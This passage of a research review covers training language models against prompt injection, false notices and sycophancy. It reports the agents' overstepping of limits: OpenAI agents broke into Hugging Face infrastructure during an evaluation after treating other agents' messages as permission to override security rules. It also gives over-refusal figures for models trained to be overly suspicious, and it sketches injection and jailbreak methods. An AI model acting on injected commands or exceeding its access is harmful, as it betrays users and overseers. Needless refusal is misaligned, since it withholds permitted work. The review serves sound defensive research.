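The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. In each, the user's text could pass for either data or an instruction. For example, the system message might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text might be "What if humans could live forever?" The model should respond "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question. A model trained this way can't resist attacks by remembering what they look like from the training examples, but its resistance still rose from 10% to 90% on one set of attacks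 and from 4% to 33% on two others.

This apparent progress in telling roles apart came from a shortcut. The model had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions, whoever asked for them. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed the shortcut and raised the two 33% scores to 96% and 72%.

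The retrained model relied on a different cue, how close an instruction was to the start of the text. In a simplified test, it resisted every attack when the task came first in the system message. Adding general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task cut its rate of resisting attacks to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm after the task. Inserting blank tokens before the task, or changing only the numbers that mark each token's position, also weakened its resistance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tags marking each role are too weak a signal. Models see few such tags during their initial training but become very good at recognising the beginning of a text.

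Wang and colleagues' remedy strengthens the signal by changing the tokens' position IDs, the numbers that help the model work out word order. Software normally numbers the tokens in a prompt 0, 1, 2 and so on. Wang and colleagues left a gap in the numbering between the system message and the user's message. If the last system token is number $k$, the first user token becomes $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same, but the position ID of every user token now also indicates which side of the gap it is on.

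The gap is a useful but incomplete fix for how models distinguish roles. On the original training set, which still allowed the task-type shortcut, it raised Llama's resistance from 33% to 62% on one set of attacks but only from 33% to 37% on another. On a third set, resistance fell from 90% to 85%. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gained 22 and 13 points on the two hardest sets. The gap also made both models less dependent on closeness to the start of the input and had little effect on ordinary tasks.

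### Making the shortcuts fail

Position and wording stop working as shortcuts if the training data includes enough cases where they lead to the wrong answer. OpenAI designed IH-Challenge, released in March 2026, around this idea, and Guo and colleagues used it to train GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning. Its tasks are simple, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word, so a failure usually means that the model mishandled the conflict between instructions, not that the task was too hard. A short program grades each reply, so the model has little room to get a good grade without doing the task.

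Two features of the training discourage shortcuts. Another model keeps writing conflicting messages aimed at the current version of GPT-5-Mini. If GPT-5-Mini starts relying on a cue, messages without that cue will succeed and reduce its reward. The training set also includes harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, a system message might give a password and state that it isn't confidential, and refusing to reveal it then counts as a failure.

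Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the improvement extended to tasks unlike those in training. On conversations collected from people trying to break earlier OpenAI models, the score rose from 84% to 95% for conflicts between system and user and from 83% to 95% for conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer. For injected commands in tool output, the score rose from 44% to 100% on an internal test but only from 88% to 91% on a public one. People paid to find new attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%.

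Training reduced over-refusal on OpenAI's own test, where the share of harmless look-alikes that the model handled correctly rose from 79% to 100%. But that test resembles the training data, and on an outside test the share went from 91% to 90%. Users also liked the trained model's replies slightly less.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the harmless look-alikes, which shows what a model learns from attacks alone. In the table, following a legitimate instruction counts as accepting good input, and following an illegitimate one counts as accepting bad input. The d-prime and criterion values are calculated from the published averages and are rough, because the two percentages come from different benchmarks.

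| | Resisted illegitimate instructions | Handled harmless look-alikes | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini before training | 84.1% | 85.0% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained without look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Trained with look-alikes | 94.1% | 95.0% | 3.2 | 0.0 |

Without look-alikes, the model became more suspicious of everything, as one would expect if training mostly moves the criterion, but its discrimination also improved. This version was the most robust, but it scored only 61% for helpfulness on safety-related conversations, compared with 77% for the version trained on everything. Adding look-alikes returned the criterion to its starting point and improved discrimination further, although some of that further improvement comes from the test that resembles the training data.

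So training on injected text can teach more than blanket suspicion. However, this model distinguishes authorised from unauthorised instructions, not true claims from false ones. Guo and colleagues report no test of sycophancy or self-correction. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, stayed at 83%, and scores on a mathematics competition rose from 93% to 94%. A model that had become much better at catching its own mistakes might have improved on the science questions, although neither exam measures self-correction directly.

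In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) improved robustness without using any realistic attacks in training. Each of their 9,544 examples contains two text-processing instructions that apply to each other. The system message might say to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response treats the user's instruction as text and wraps it in tags. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, to prefer that response.

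They then measured how well the models did realistic tasks with a conflict present, as a percentage of how well they did without one. The average rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. The tests covered tool use, access controls and six languages, none of which resembles swapping the case of letters. The models can't have learned the vocabulary or topics of attacks, because they never saw an attack. They also can't have learned that certain tasks count as instructions, because each instruction appeared sometimes in the system message and sometimes in the user's.

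This design still allows one shortcut, because a model could do well by learning only that earlier text takes priority. In training, the message that should take priority always comes first. Ordinary conversations follow the same order, with system messages before user messages and user messages before tool output. Some of the models in these experiments also did better on certain tasks with a conflict present than without one, which Chen and colleagues regard as a sign of excessive defence.

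The practical case for such training is strong. Chen and colleagues cite a recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of the AI model host Hugging Face to find information that would help them in an evaluation. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override their security instructions. They might not have done so if they had better understood whose instructions to follow.

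### From false commands to false notices

Knowing who has authority doesn't help a model when an authorised user asks it to act on a false message. To study this situation in *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices asking for payments, passwords or changes of plan, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated how credible a notice was, from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to follow the notice, using simulated tools.

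The models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. Of the harmful requests in notices rated 3 or lower, Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 27% and Qwen3-14B carried out 99%. Asking for a rating did make the models more careful, since the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the researchers skipped that step.

Warnings in the prompt mainly made models act less. A simple warning that some information might be misleading cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. In signal detection terms, Gemini became less willing to act (the criterion rose from about −0.3 to 0.8), and its actions distinguished genuine notices from false ones less well (d-prime fell from about 1.8 to 1.4). The same warning improved how well the models' credibility ratings separated false notices from genuine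 ones, so a defence can improve a model's ratings without improving its actions.

Training worked better. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse 249 false notices and carry out the requested action for 249 genuine ones. They tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and on 203 genuine requests. The table shows each rate before and after training, with d-prime and criterion calculated from the rates.

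| | Acted on real attacks | Acted on genuine requests | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, after rating credibility | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% | 1.2 → 2.4 | −1.4 → −0.6 |
| Llama, without rating | 92.2% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.3% | 0.5 → 1.9 | −1.7 → −1.5 |
| Gemma, after rating credibility | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% | 0.8 → 2.0 | −1.5 → 0.0 |
| Gemma, without rating | 93.6% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.0% | 0.4 → 2.5 | −1.7 → −1.1 |

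Discrimination improved in every row, and the criterion usually became stricter. Both models were much safer when they rated the message first, so the training did not fully replace the prompt to stop and think. Llama's improvement without the rating varied so much across three training runs that it could be due to chance.

What the models learn depends heavily on the mix of training examples. When the researchers trained a comparison group of the same models only on genuine notices, the models acted on 97% to 99% of the attacks, more than before any training. Training GPT-5-Mini without harmless look-alikes caused the opposite problem, making it too suspicious.

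It is less clear what the models learned to distinguish. Scam messages tend to look like scams, so a model could do well by recognising that type of message. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the researchers did not fine-tune, refused every false notice that asked for a password or payment but acted on 48% of those about schedules, locations and procedures. A model can't tell from a notice alone whether a meeting has really moved. Training can't teach a model to separate true notices from false ones when the text contains no usable difference, and the same limit applies to people trying to spot liars.

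*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used falsehoods that a model can check against what it knows. In one prompt, a user presents a home-made theory in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, works through three examples, and asks for the actual force on a real object. The theory gives 24 newtons and ordinary physics gives 8. The researchers trained four models on matched cases where the prompt's rule did or didn't apply to the question. They then measured the share of correct answers among responses that matched either the correct answer or the one the false rule gives.

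That share rose by 6 to 23 percentage points for three of the models and stayed about the same for the smallest. The models also got better at following rules that did apply, so they had not simply become reluctant to use what was in the prompt. The same training without the cases in which the rule didn't apply lowered Qwen3-8B's share from 28% to 17%.

The researchers also checked for shortcuts, which few studies of this kind do. A model might have learned to reject any rule whose description contains a word such as "private". They described the same rule as private in one prompt and official in another, while stating in both that it applied to the question. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to both prompts in 97% of cases. Rewording the statements about where a rule came from reduced the benefit of training on average but did not remove it. These results are some of the better evidence that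 paired examples can teach a model to judge whether a claim applies. The ability is still limited, since even the best trained model gave answers that followed the false rule more often than the facts.

### The missing test

A search turned up no study that trains a model to resist injected text and then measures whether it is less sycophantic or better at correcting its own errors. The experiments described here test how models respond to attacks, false notices and harmless requests, and measure their general ability. They show how far resistance spreads from one kind of outside text to another, but not whether the model also comes to distrust its own replies.

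*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) comes closest to testing transfer, though it starts from sycophancy rather than distrust of injected text. The researchers altered a model's internal activity during fine-tuning to change how sycophantic it became. They then removed the alteration and tested the model on 400 prompts designed to reveal sycophancy and 296 clearly harmful requests. Sycophancy rose or fell depending on the alteration, but refusal of harmful requests did not consistently change with it. If one general tendency to comply led the model to give in to both mistaken users and harmful requests, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests should have risen and fallen together. This result makes it harder to assume that resistance to injected commands would carry over to sycophancy. However, harmful requests differ from injected commands, and transfer might not work the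 same way in both directions.

The direct test would not be expensive. OpenAI has released the IH-Challenge training set, and the case-swapping examples of Chen and colleagues worked on models small enough for a university laboratory. Those examples would suit the test especially well because they contain no factual errors, no disagreement with a user and no mistakes in the model's own text. If a model trained on them began to accept more true corrections and fewer false ones, or to fix errors in its own replies while leaving sound work alone, the improvement could not have come from practising those tasks. Researchers would also need a control model with the same amount of training on conflict-free examples, since any further training can change how readily a model goes along with what it reads.

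## Does training against sycophancy improve judgement or only make a model stubborn?

Developers also train models against sycophancy directly, by rewarding them for keeping right answers when a user favours wrong ones. A model trained this way could learn to judge what users tell it, or only to keep its answers even when the user is right. Until recently, most studies challenged models only when they were right, so researchers couldn't tell from the results which of these the models had learned.

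### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

A user who mentions liking answer A has given the model no reason to choose A. Consistency training teaches a model to ignore such remarks. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a clean prompt, such as an exam question, and make a wrapped version in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They then train the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the clean one.

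They tried two ways of doing this. In output matching, the model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning makes the same answer more probable after the wrapped prompt. Activation matching works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. If $h_{t,l}$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\bigl\| h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean}) \bigr\|^2,$$

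where $h^0$ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Neither method needs anyone to write correct answers, because the model supplies its own targets.

The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested.

| | Before training | Outputs matched | Activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
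| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the same exam without suggestions changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The gains were smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions. Direct preference optimisation, which also pushes the model away from the answer it gave under the user's influence, made Gemini more sycophantic, and it then avoided only 73.0% of the wrong suggestions.

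The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output matching moved the activations for the prompts with and without the user's opinion further apart. So a model can learn to answer as if the opinion weren't there while still processing the two prompts differently.

Irpan and colleagues used the same methods against jailbreaks. These are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as a role-play, so that a model answers it instead of refusing. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two sets of jailbreaks and two small sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. The d-prime and criterion values are rough estimates calculated from these averages.

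| | Answered disguised harmful requests | Answered harmless look-alikes | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.5% | 93.8% | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Activations matched | 38.1% | 88.3% | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Outputs matched | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Output matching improved discrimination a lot and made the model much stricter. Irpan and colleagues left harmless look-alikes out of the training and expect adding them to reduce the over-refusal, as it did for GPT-5-Mini.

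Irpan and colleagues trained separate models for sycophancy and for jailbreaks, and they report no test of either kind of model on the other problem. Their results show that the same training method works for both problems, but not that training a model to resist one helps it resist the other.

The sycophancy test also doesn't measure whether the model would accept a correct suggestion, because the user's suggestion was always wrong. If the training worked perfectly, the model would give the same answer whatever the user suggested, so it would keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The training does include questions that the model gets wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much.

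### Giving way more without judging worse

How much damage this could do depends on whether pushback from a user lowers a model's discrimination or only moves its criterion. Basta and colleagues measured both effects, and their results for Ministral 3 14B, an open model from the French company Mistral, show the difference. In one condition, the user only asked the model to double-check its answer. In another, the user disagreed and named a different answer. In a third, the user also cited a textbook, which was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

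| | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 11% | 39% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Plain disagreement | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| Cited textbook | 78% | 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |

When the user disagreed, Ministral gave up almost five times as many right answers as when the user only asked it to double-check. It also corrected about twice as many wrong answers, and its d-prime hardly changed, so the disagreement had moved its criterion for changing its answer. Most tests of sycophancy would record the lost right answers as a serious failure of judgement. The comparison isn't perfect, because the request to double-check didn't name an alternative, so Ministral had to find the right answer by itself.

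Ministral had no way to look up a cited textbook, but citations made it give in more often and distinguish right users from wrong ones less well. Citations weakened this ability in four of the seven models that Basta and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 97% of the wrong corrections that cited an invented book and 93% of the right ones that cited a real book. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, and the two GPT-6 models gave in less often when the wording was stronger.

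If plain disagreement mainly moves a model's criterion for changing its answer, training can undo most of the visible sycophancy by moving the criterion back. The model would then keep more of its right answers but also reject more useful corrections. The problem with citations needs a different remedy, because the model has to learn to give little weight to references it cannot check.

The same study also suggests that yielding on answers and yielding on actions are different problems. Basta and colleagues had the models act as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never changed an address without confirmation, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which gave way on nearly every answer, so it could follow a rule about who was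 authorised while believing almost anything a user told it. Ministral 3 3B broke the rule, mostly when the user claimed to be an authority. The test used only one type of scenario, but the result fits the pattern in training against injected text, where models learn whose instructions to follow without necessarily learning whose claims to believe.

### What happens when the user is right

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods against sycophancy make models reject good corrections. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, the user suggested the correct answer but admitted to being unsure. The table shows how often the models accepted the correction.

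| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with wrong users | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without step rewards | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

The fine-tuned models rejected more than half of the correct suggestions. We can't tell how much of this the fine-tuning caused, because the comparison has no figures for the models with neither fine-tuning nor a special prompt. The fine-tuning also did little to reduce sycophancy. Qwen answered 56.7% of questions correctly when the user said nothing misleading and 11.5% when the question contained a user's error. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the questions with errors only to 21.6%.

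SMART, the method that Beigi and colleagues propose, raised it to 50.3%. It trains the model's reasoning and not just its final answer. A search program first explores many lines of reasoning for each question, trying more branches where the model is less certain what to write next. It scores each step by how much the step reduces uncertainty about the correct answer $Y^*$:

$$r_t = H(Y^* \mid z_{t-1}) - H(Y^* \mid z_t),$$

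where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $z_t$ is the reasoning up to step $t$. Reinforcement learning then rewards useful steps as well as correct final answers. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Qwen to imitate the same reasoning, it reached only 32.8%.

Training against one kind of sycophancy also helped with another. Before training, Llama 2 gave a correct final answer to 12.4% of questions after a user challenged its right answer. SMART raised this to 31.6% when the training contained only questions that included a user's error. Training only on challenges raised accuracy on questions with errors from 6.8% to 35.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions with errors lowered accuracy under challenge to 8.2%. Training a model to reason about a user's claims therefore seems to generalize better than training it to disagree. However, both tests involve a mistaken user, neither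 requires the model to find a mistake unprompted, and all three models are small and old.

An earlier study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), shows more directly what one-sided training does. The researchers had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored a point if it was right, plus a point for every right answer that followed from it. They then used preference optimisation to favour replies with higher scores. Some examples rewarded holding on to a right answer, and others rewarded accepting one. They trained one version of each model only to resist persuasion, one only to accept it, and one on a balanced mixture.

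The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on new debates. The d-prime and criterion values are approximate because they count every failure to keep a right answer as acceptance of a wrong one.

| | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right answer | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 59% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Trained only to accept | 28% | 57% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Trained only to resist | 55% | 19% | −0.7 | 0.5 |
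| Balanced training | 62% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.0 |

A negative d-prime means the model accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. Training only to resist made Llama more stubborn and no better at judging. Balanced training taught it to keep more right answers without accepting fewer good corrections. After balanced training, a larger version, Llama 3.1 70B, kept more right answers and accepted more good corrections. It also stopped losing accuracy when a user asked whether it was sure, a question that had cut its accuracy from 73% to 40% before training.

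Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the smaller Llama decided whether to switch answers after balanced training. They could predict its decision with 96% accuracy from the probabilities it gave to its original answer and to the proposed one. Neither how confident each side sounded nor whether the proposed answer was right significantly improved the prediction. The model had apparently learned to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one. This checks the content of the answers, and it requires the model to allow that its own may be wrong. But as with Lucy's remark about Gil, the check happens only because somebody else has proposed an alternative.

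### Do pressure and evidence work through the same machinery?

Balanced training has not solved the problem everywhere. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with two kinds of follow-up message. If the model's answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If its answer was wrong, it received a reference note with supporting evidence. A good model should keep its answer after the first kind of message and change it after the second.

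This distinction is easier than the one Basta and colleagues tested, because the messages differ. A model could do well just by noticing whether a message contains evidence. When correct and mistaken users send the same message, the model has to check the answer.

Ma and colleagues used preference optimisation to train each model in three ways: to resist pressure, to follow evidence, or to do both. They then tested each model on four sets of questions, for a total of 16 pairings of model and question set.

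Training to resist pressure worked in 12 pairings, but in 9 of those the model also became less likely to follow evidence when it was presented in at least one of two ways. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking test, but also followed good evidence 53.7 points less often. In three pairings, the loss was 3 points or less. Training models both to resist pressure and to follow evidence improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 pairings.

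The four pairings in which training to resist pressure failed all involved Qwen3-8B. The model rarely gave in before the training, but gave in more often afterwards on every question set. Preference optimisation had also backfired on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also resistant already. Perhaps a model that rarely gives in supplies too few examples of what to avoid.

To find out why resistance and responsiveness are so hard to separate, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model most involved in giving in to pressure and those most involved in following evidence. On one question set, the top 50 neurons for each behaviour had 32 to 45 in common, and the top 50 attention heads, which move information between tokens, had 26 to 35 in common. If the same parts produce both behaviours, training that weakens one will tend to weaken the other. The overlap may be somewhat inflated, though.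 They measured each behaviour against a conversation with no follow-up message, so parts that respond to any follow-up could appear on both lists.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models give way to users mostly because they have a general tendency to revise answers in response to new text. The researchers tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two from OpenAI, the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. All four models followed false claims from sources other than the user, and followed an apparently expert source more often than the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, so seeking the user's approval explains little of the effect.

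The models that deferred least to users also deferred least to sources described as trustworthy. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%. System prompts that warned models only about users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources.

This comparison doesn't show that Opus has better judgement than Sonnet, because Opus was too stubborn and Sonnet was too trusting. Half of the suggestions were correct, so a model that could always tell right from wrong would have adopted 50% of them, whoever made them. Even if every suggestion that Opus accepted from trustworthy sources was correct, it rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Sonnet accepted at least 96% of the incorrect suggestions.

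Shapira and colleagues also found evidence that a model's sycophancy and its acceptance of correct claims depend on some of the same weights, or adjustable numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they identified the weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers and least to ordinary ones, then set 1,000 of them, out of billions, to zero. Both models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and new wordings, but also accepted fewer correct claims from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed.

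When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. Training may therefore be able to affect one behaviour more than the other.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* offers some support for this. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed how much attention a model gives to different parts of its prompt, without training it. The model first quotes the parts that contain user pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. When it answers, the software reduces attention to the first and increases attention to the second. In Qwen3.5-9B, when the user wrongly contradicted a supplied passage, the share of answers that followed the user fell from 22.5% to 5.5%, and the share that followed the passage rose from 44.0% to 58.2%.

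So a model can show one behaviour without the other, even if the two share mechanisms. However, the passages in this test were deliberately false, and the model succeeded by believing them. He and colleagues have shown how to make a model trust documents over users, which is useful only if the documents are reliable. An attacker who can plant text in a web page would benefit from the same change.

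### Giving the model room to think

The trade-off may also depend on how much a model can write before it commits to an answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could reply freely up to a length limit, after which Lee read off their final choice. The d-prime and criterion in the table are calculated from the published rates.

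| | Reply limit (tokens) | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | d-prime | Criterion | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | 0.2 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | 0.9 | 0.6 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 0.3 | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | 1.0 | 0.7 | +3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | 0.4 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
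| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | 0.4 | 0.6 | +2.2 |

With longer replies, the Qwen models became much better at telling when to change their answers. They needed no new training, and the user's message was the same every time and never named an alternative. With four options, a model that always switched from a wrong answer at random would be right only a third of the time, so correcting 43% of wrong answers takes more than a willingness to switch. The models had made these mistakes themselves; they were not planted. OLMo, from a different developer, benefited much less, though its shorter reply limit was already more generous than Qwen's.

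A challenge of this kind doesn't help every model on every task. If $a$ is the share of questions that the model first answers correctly, $H$ the share of wrong answers it corrects, and $F$ the share of right answers it gives up, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)H - aF,$$

so the challenge helps only if $a < H/(H+F)$. On an easier exam, OLMo corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers and gave up 12.8% of its right ones, which puts the break-even point at 74.2%. Its initial accuracy was 76.6%, so the challenge slightly reduced its score, even though it was much more likely to fix a mistake than to make one.

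Lee then tested whether the same internal signal predicts both kinds of change. Using the models' activations from just before they replied, Lee trained a simple classifier to recognise which wrong answers a model would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped to predict which right answers the model would give up, in all three models. With long replies, it no longer improved predictions based on the model's own confidence. The activations came from before the reply, so the length limit could not have affected them. The difference between correcting wrong answers and giving up right ones therefore seems to arise while the model is working through its reply.

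This could explain some of the trade-offs in other studies, if their models had to answer quickly. When Lee altered the activations of Qwen3-4B and made it answer without reasoning, one setting cut the share of right answers it gave up from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee did not repeat this with full replies from the Qwen models or train any model against sycophancy, so it is unknown whether training would avoid the trade-off if the model could reason before answering. The success of SMART, which rewards useful reasoning, suggests that it might.

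Lee's work also casts doubt on one part of the evidence for shared machinery. Ma and colleagues found that pressure and evidence shift activations, on average, in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of typically about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 between comparable directions but withdrew the result because randomly shuffling the labels produced values of 0.6 to 0.9. The evidence from overlapping components and from removing weights doesn't depend on this measure.

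Longer reasoning alone is not enough, however. Beigi and colleagues found that telling Llama 2 to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 12.4% to 8.1% after a user challenged its answer. A model that reasons poorly can use the extra steps to find reasons why the user is right.

### Does sycophancy training change how well a model knows what it knows?

To judge a correction well, a model must estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. Calibration measures the accuracy of these estimates. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. If training a model to be sycophantic damaged its calibration, this would suggest that deferring to users is connected to misjudging its own answers, and that training against sycophancy might improve that judgement.

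Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, looked for such damage. Sahoo used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. Sahoo then gave it 1,000 exam questions, sorted its answers into groups by confidence, and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

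where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ the total. This calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Despite the study's title, calibration did not collapse.

This null result is very weak evidence that sycophancy and calibration are independent. The 95% intervals run from 0.075 to 0.126 before training and from 0.082 to 0.135 after it, so the study could easily have missed a 20% increase. It also tested only one model, Qwen, after a short training run that may not have made it very sycophantic. Before training, Qwen corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo thinks this resistance may have weakened the effect. The exam questions contained no user opinions, so the study would have missed poor calibration that appears only under pressure.

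Even a clear result would not have answered the more useful question of whether training against sycophancy improves calibration. Training a model to flatter users might harm its calibration even if training it to resist them brings no improvement. To find out, researchers would need to train several models against sycophancy and measure their calibration before and after, both with and without a user who disagrees.

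## Do models check their own words as hard as the words of others?

When a user challenges an answer, the model has a reason to check it again, but most mistakes go unchallenged. A model can write a wrong number and build on it in the next sentence before anyone else can object. People judge their own arguments more strictly when they think a stranger wrote them, and many models show a similar gap. Its size varies greatly between models, and it seems to have several causes.

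### The same mistake in two places

For Self-Correction Bench, Tsui made two versions of each test, one with a mistake in the user's message and one with the same mistake prefilled in the model's own reply. In both versions, the model succeeds if it reaches the right answer.

The easiest of the three sets of mistakes has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted an error into each of 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems. The hardest has 448 solutions to more difficult problems, with mistakes that another language model actually made. The table gives averages for 14 open models from 2024 and 2025, none of which reasoned at length before answering.

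| | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Corrected in the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Corrected in its own reply after "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The self-correction blind spot compares the first two rows:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

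A model's blind spot is 0 if it corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 1 if it corrects the user's errors but never its own. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B corrected 55.6% of the school mathematics errors in the user's message and 36.3% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, or about 35%.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across all 14 models and three sets. Two Anthropic models that accept prefill had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The problem also appears outside mathematics, where four of the open models averaged 62.8% on logic puzzles and on tracking shuffled objects.

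Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the mistakes in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%, although it can almost certainly answer such questions correctly.

The two versions of the test differ in the model's position in the conversation as well as in the label. A model replying to a user starts a new turn and can solve the problem from scratch without examining the user's mistake, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has finished its task and will most likely stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of role from that of position. The blind spot therefore measures whether a model will correct a finished statement without prompting, and only partly whether it is more lenient because the statement is its own.

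### Why "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. On the trivial questions, models did slightly better after "Wait" than when the user had made the mistake.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The replies in ordinary fine-tuning examples are polished, and their writers rarely say something wrong and then take it back. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in five collections of ordinary examples, and the median example in each collection had none. In two collections of text by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models write much more, which explains part of this difference, and "however" doesn't always introduce a correction. Still, the counts suggest why one word can have such a large effect. In the text that models learn from, a writer who says "Wait"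 usually reconsiders, so reconsidering becomes a likely continuation.

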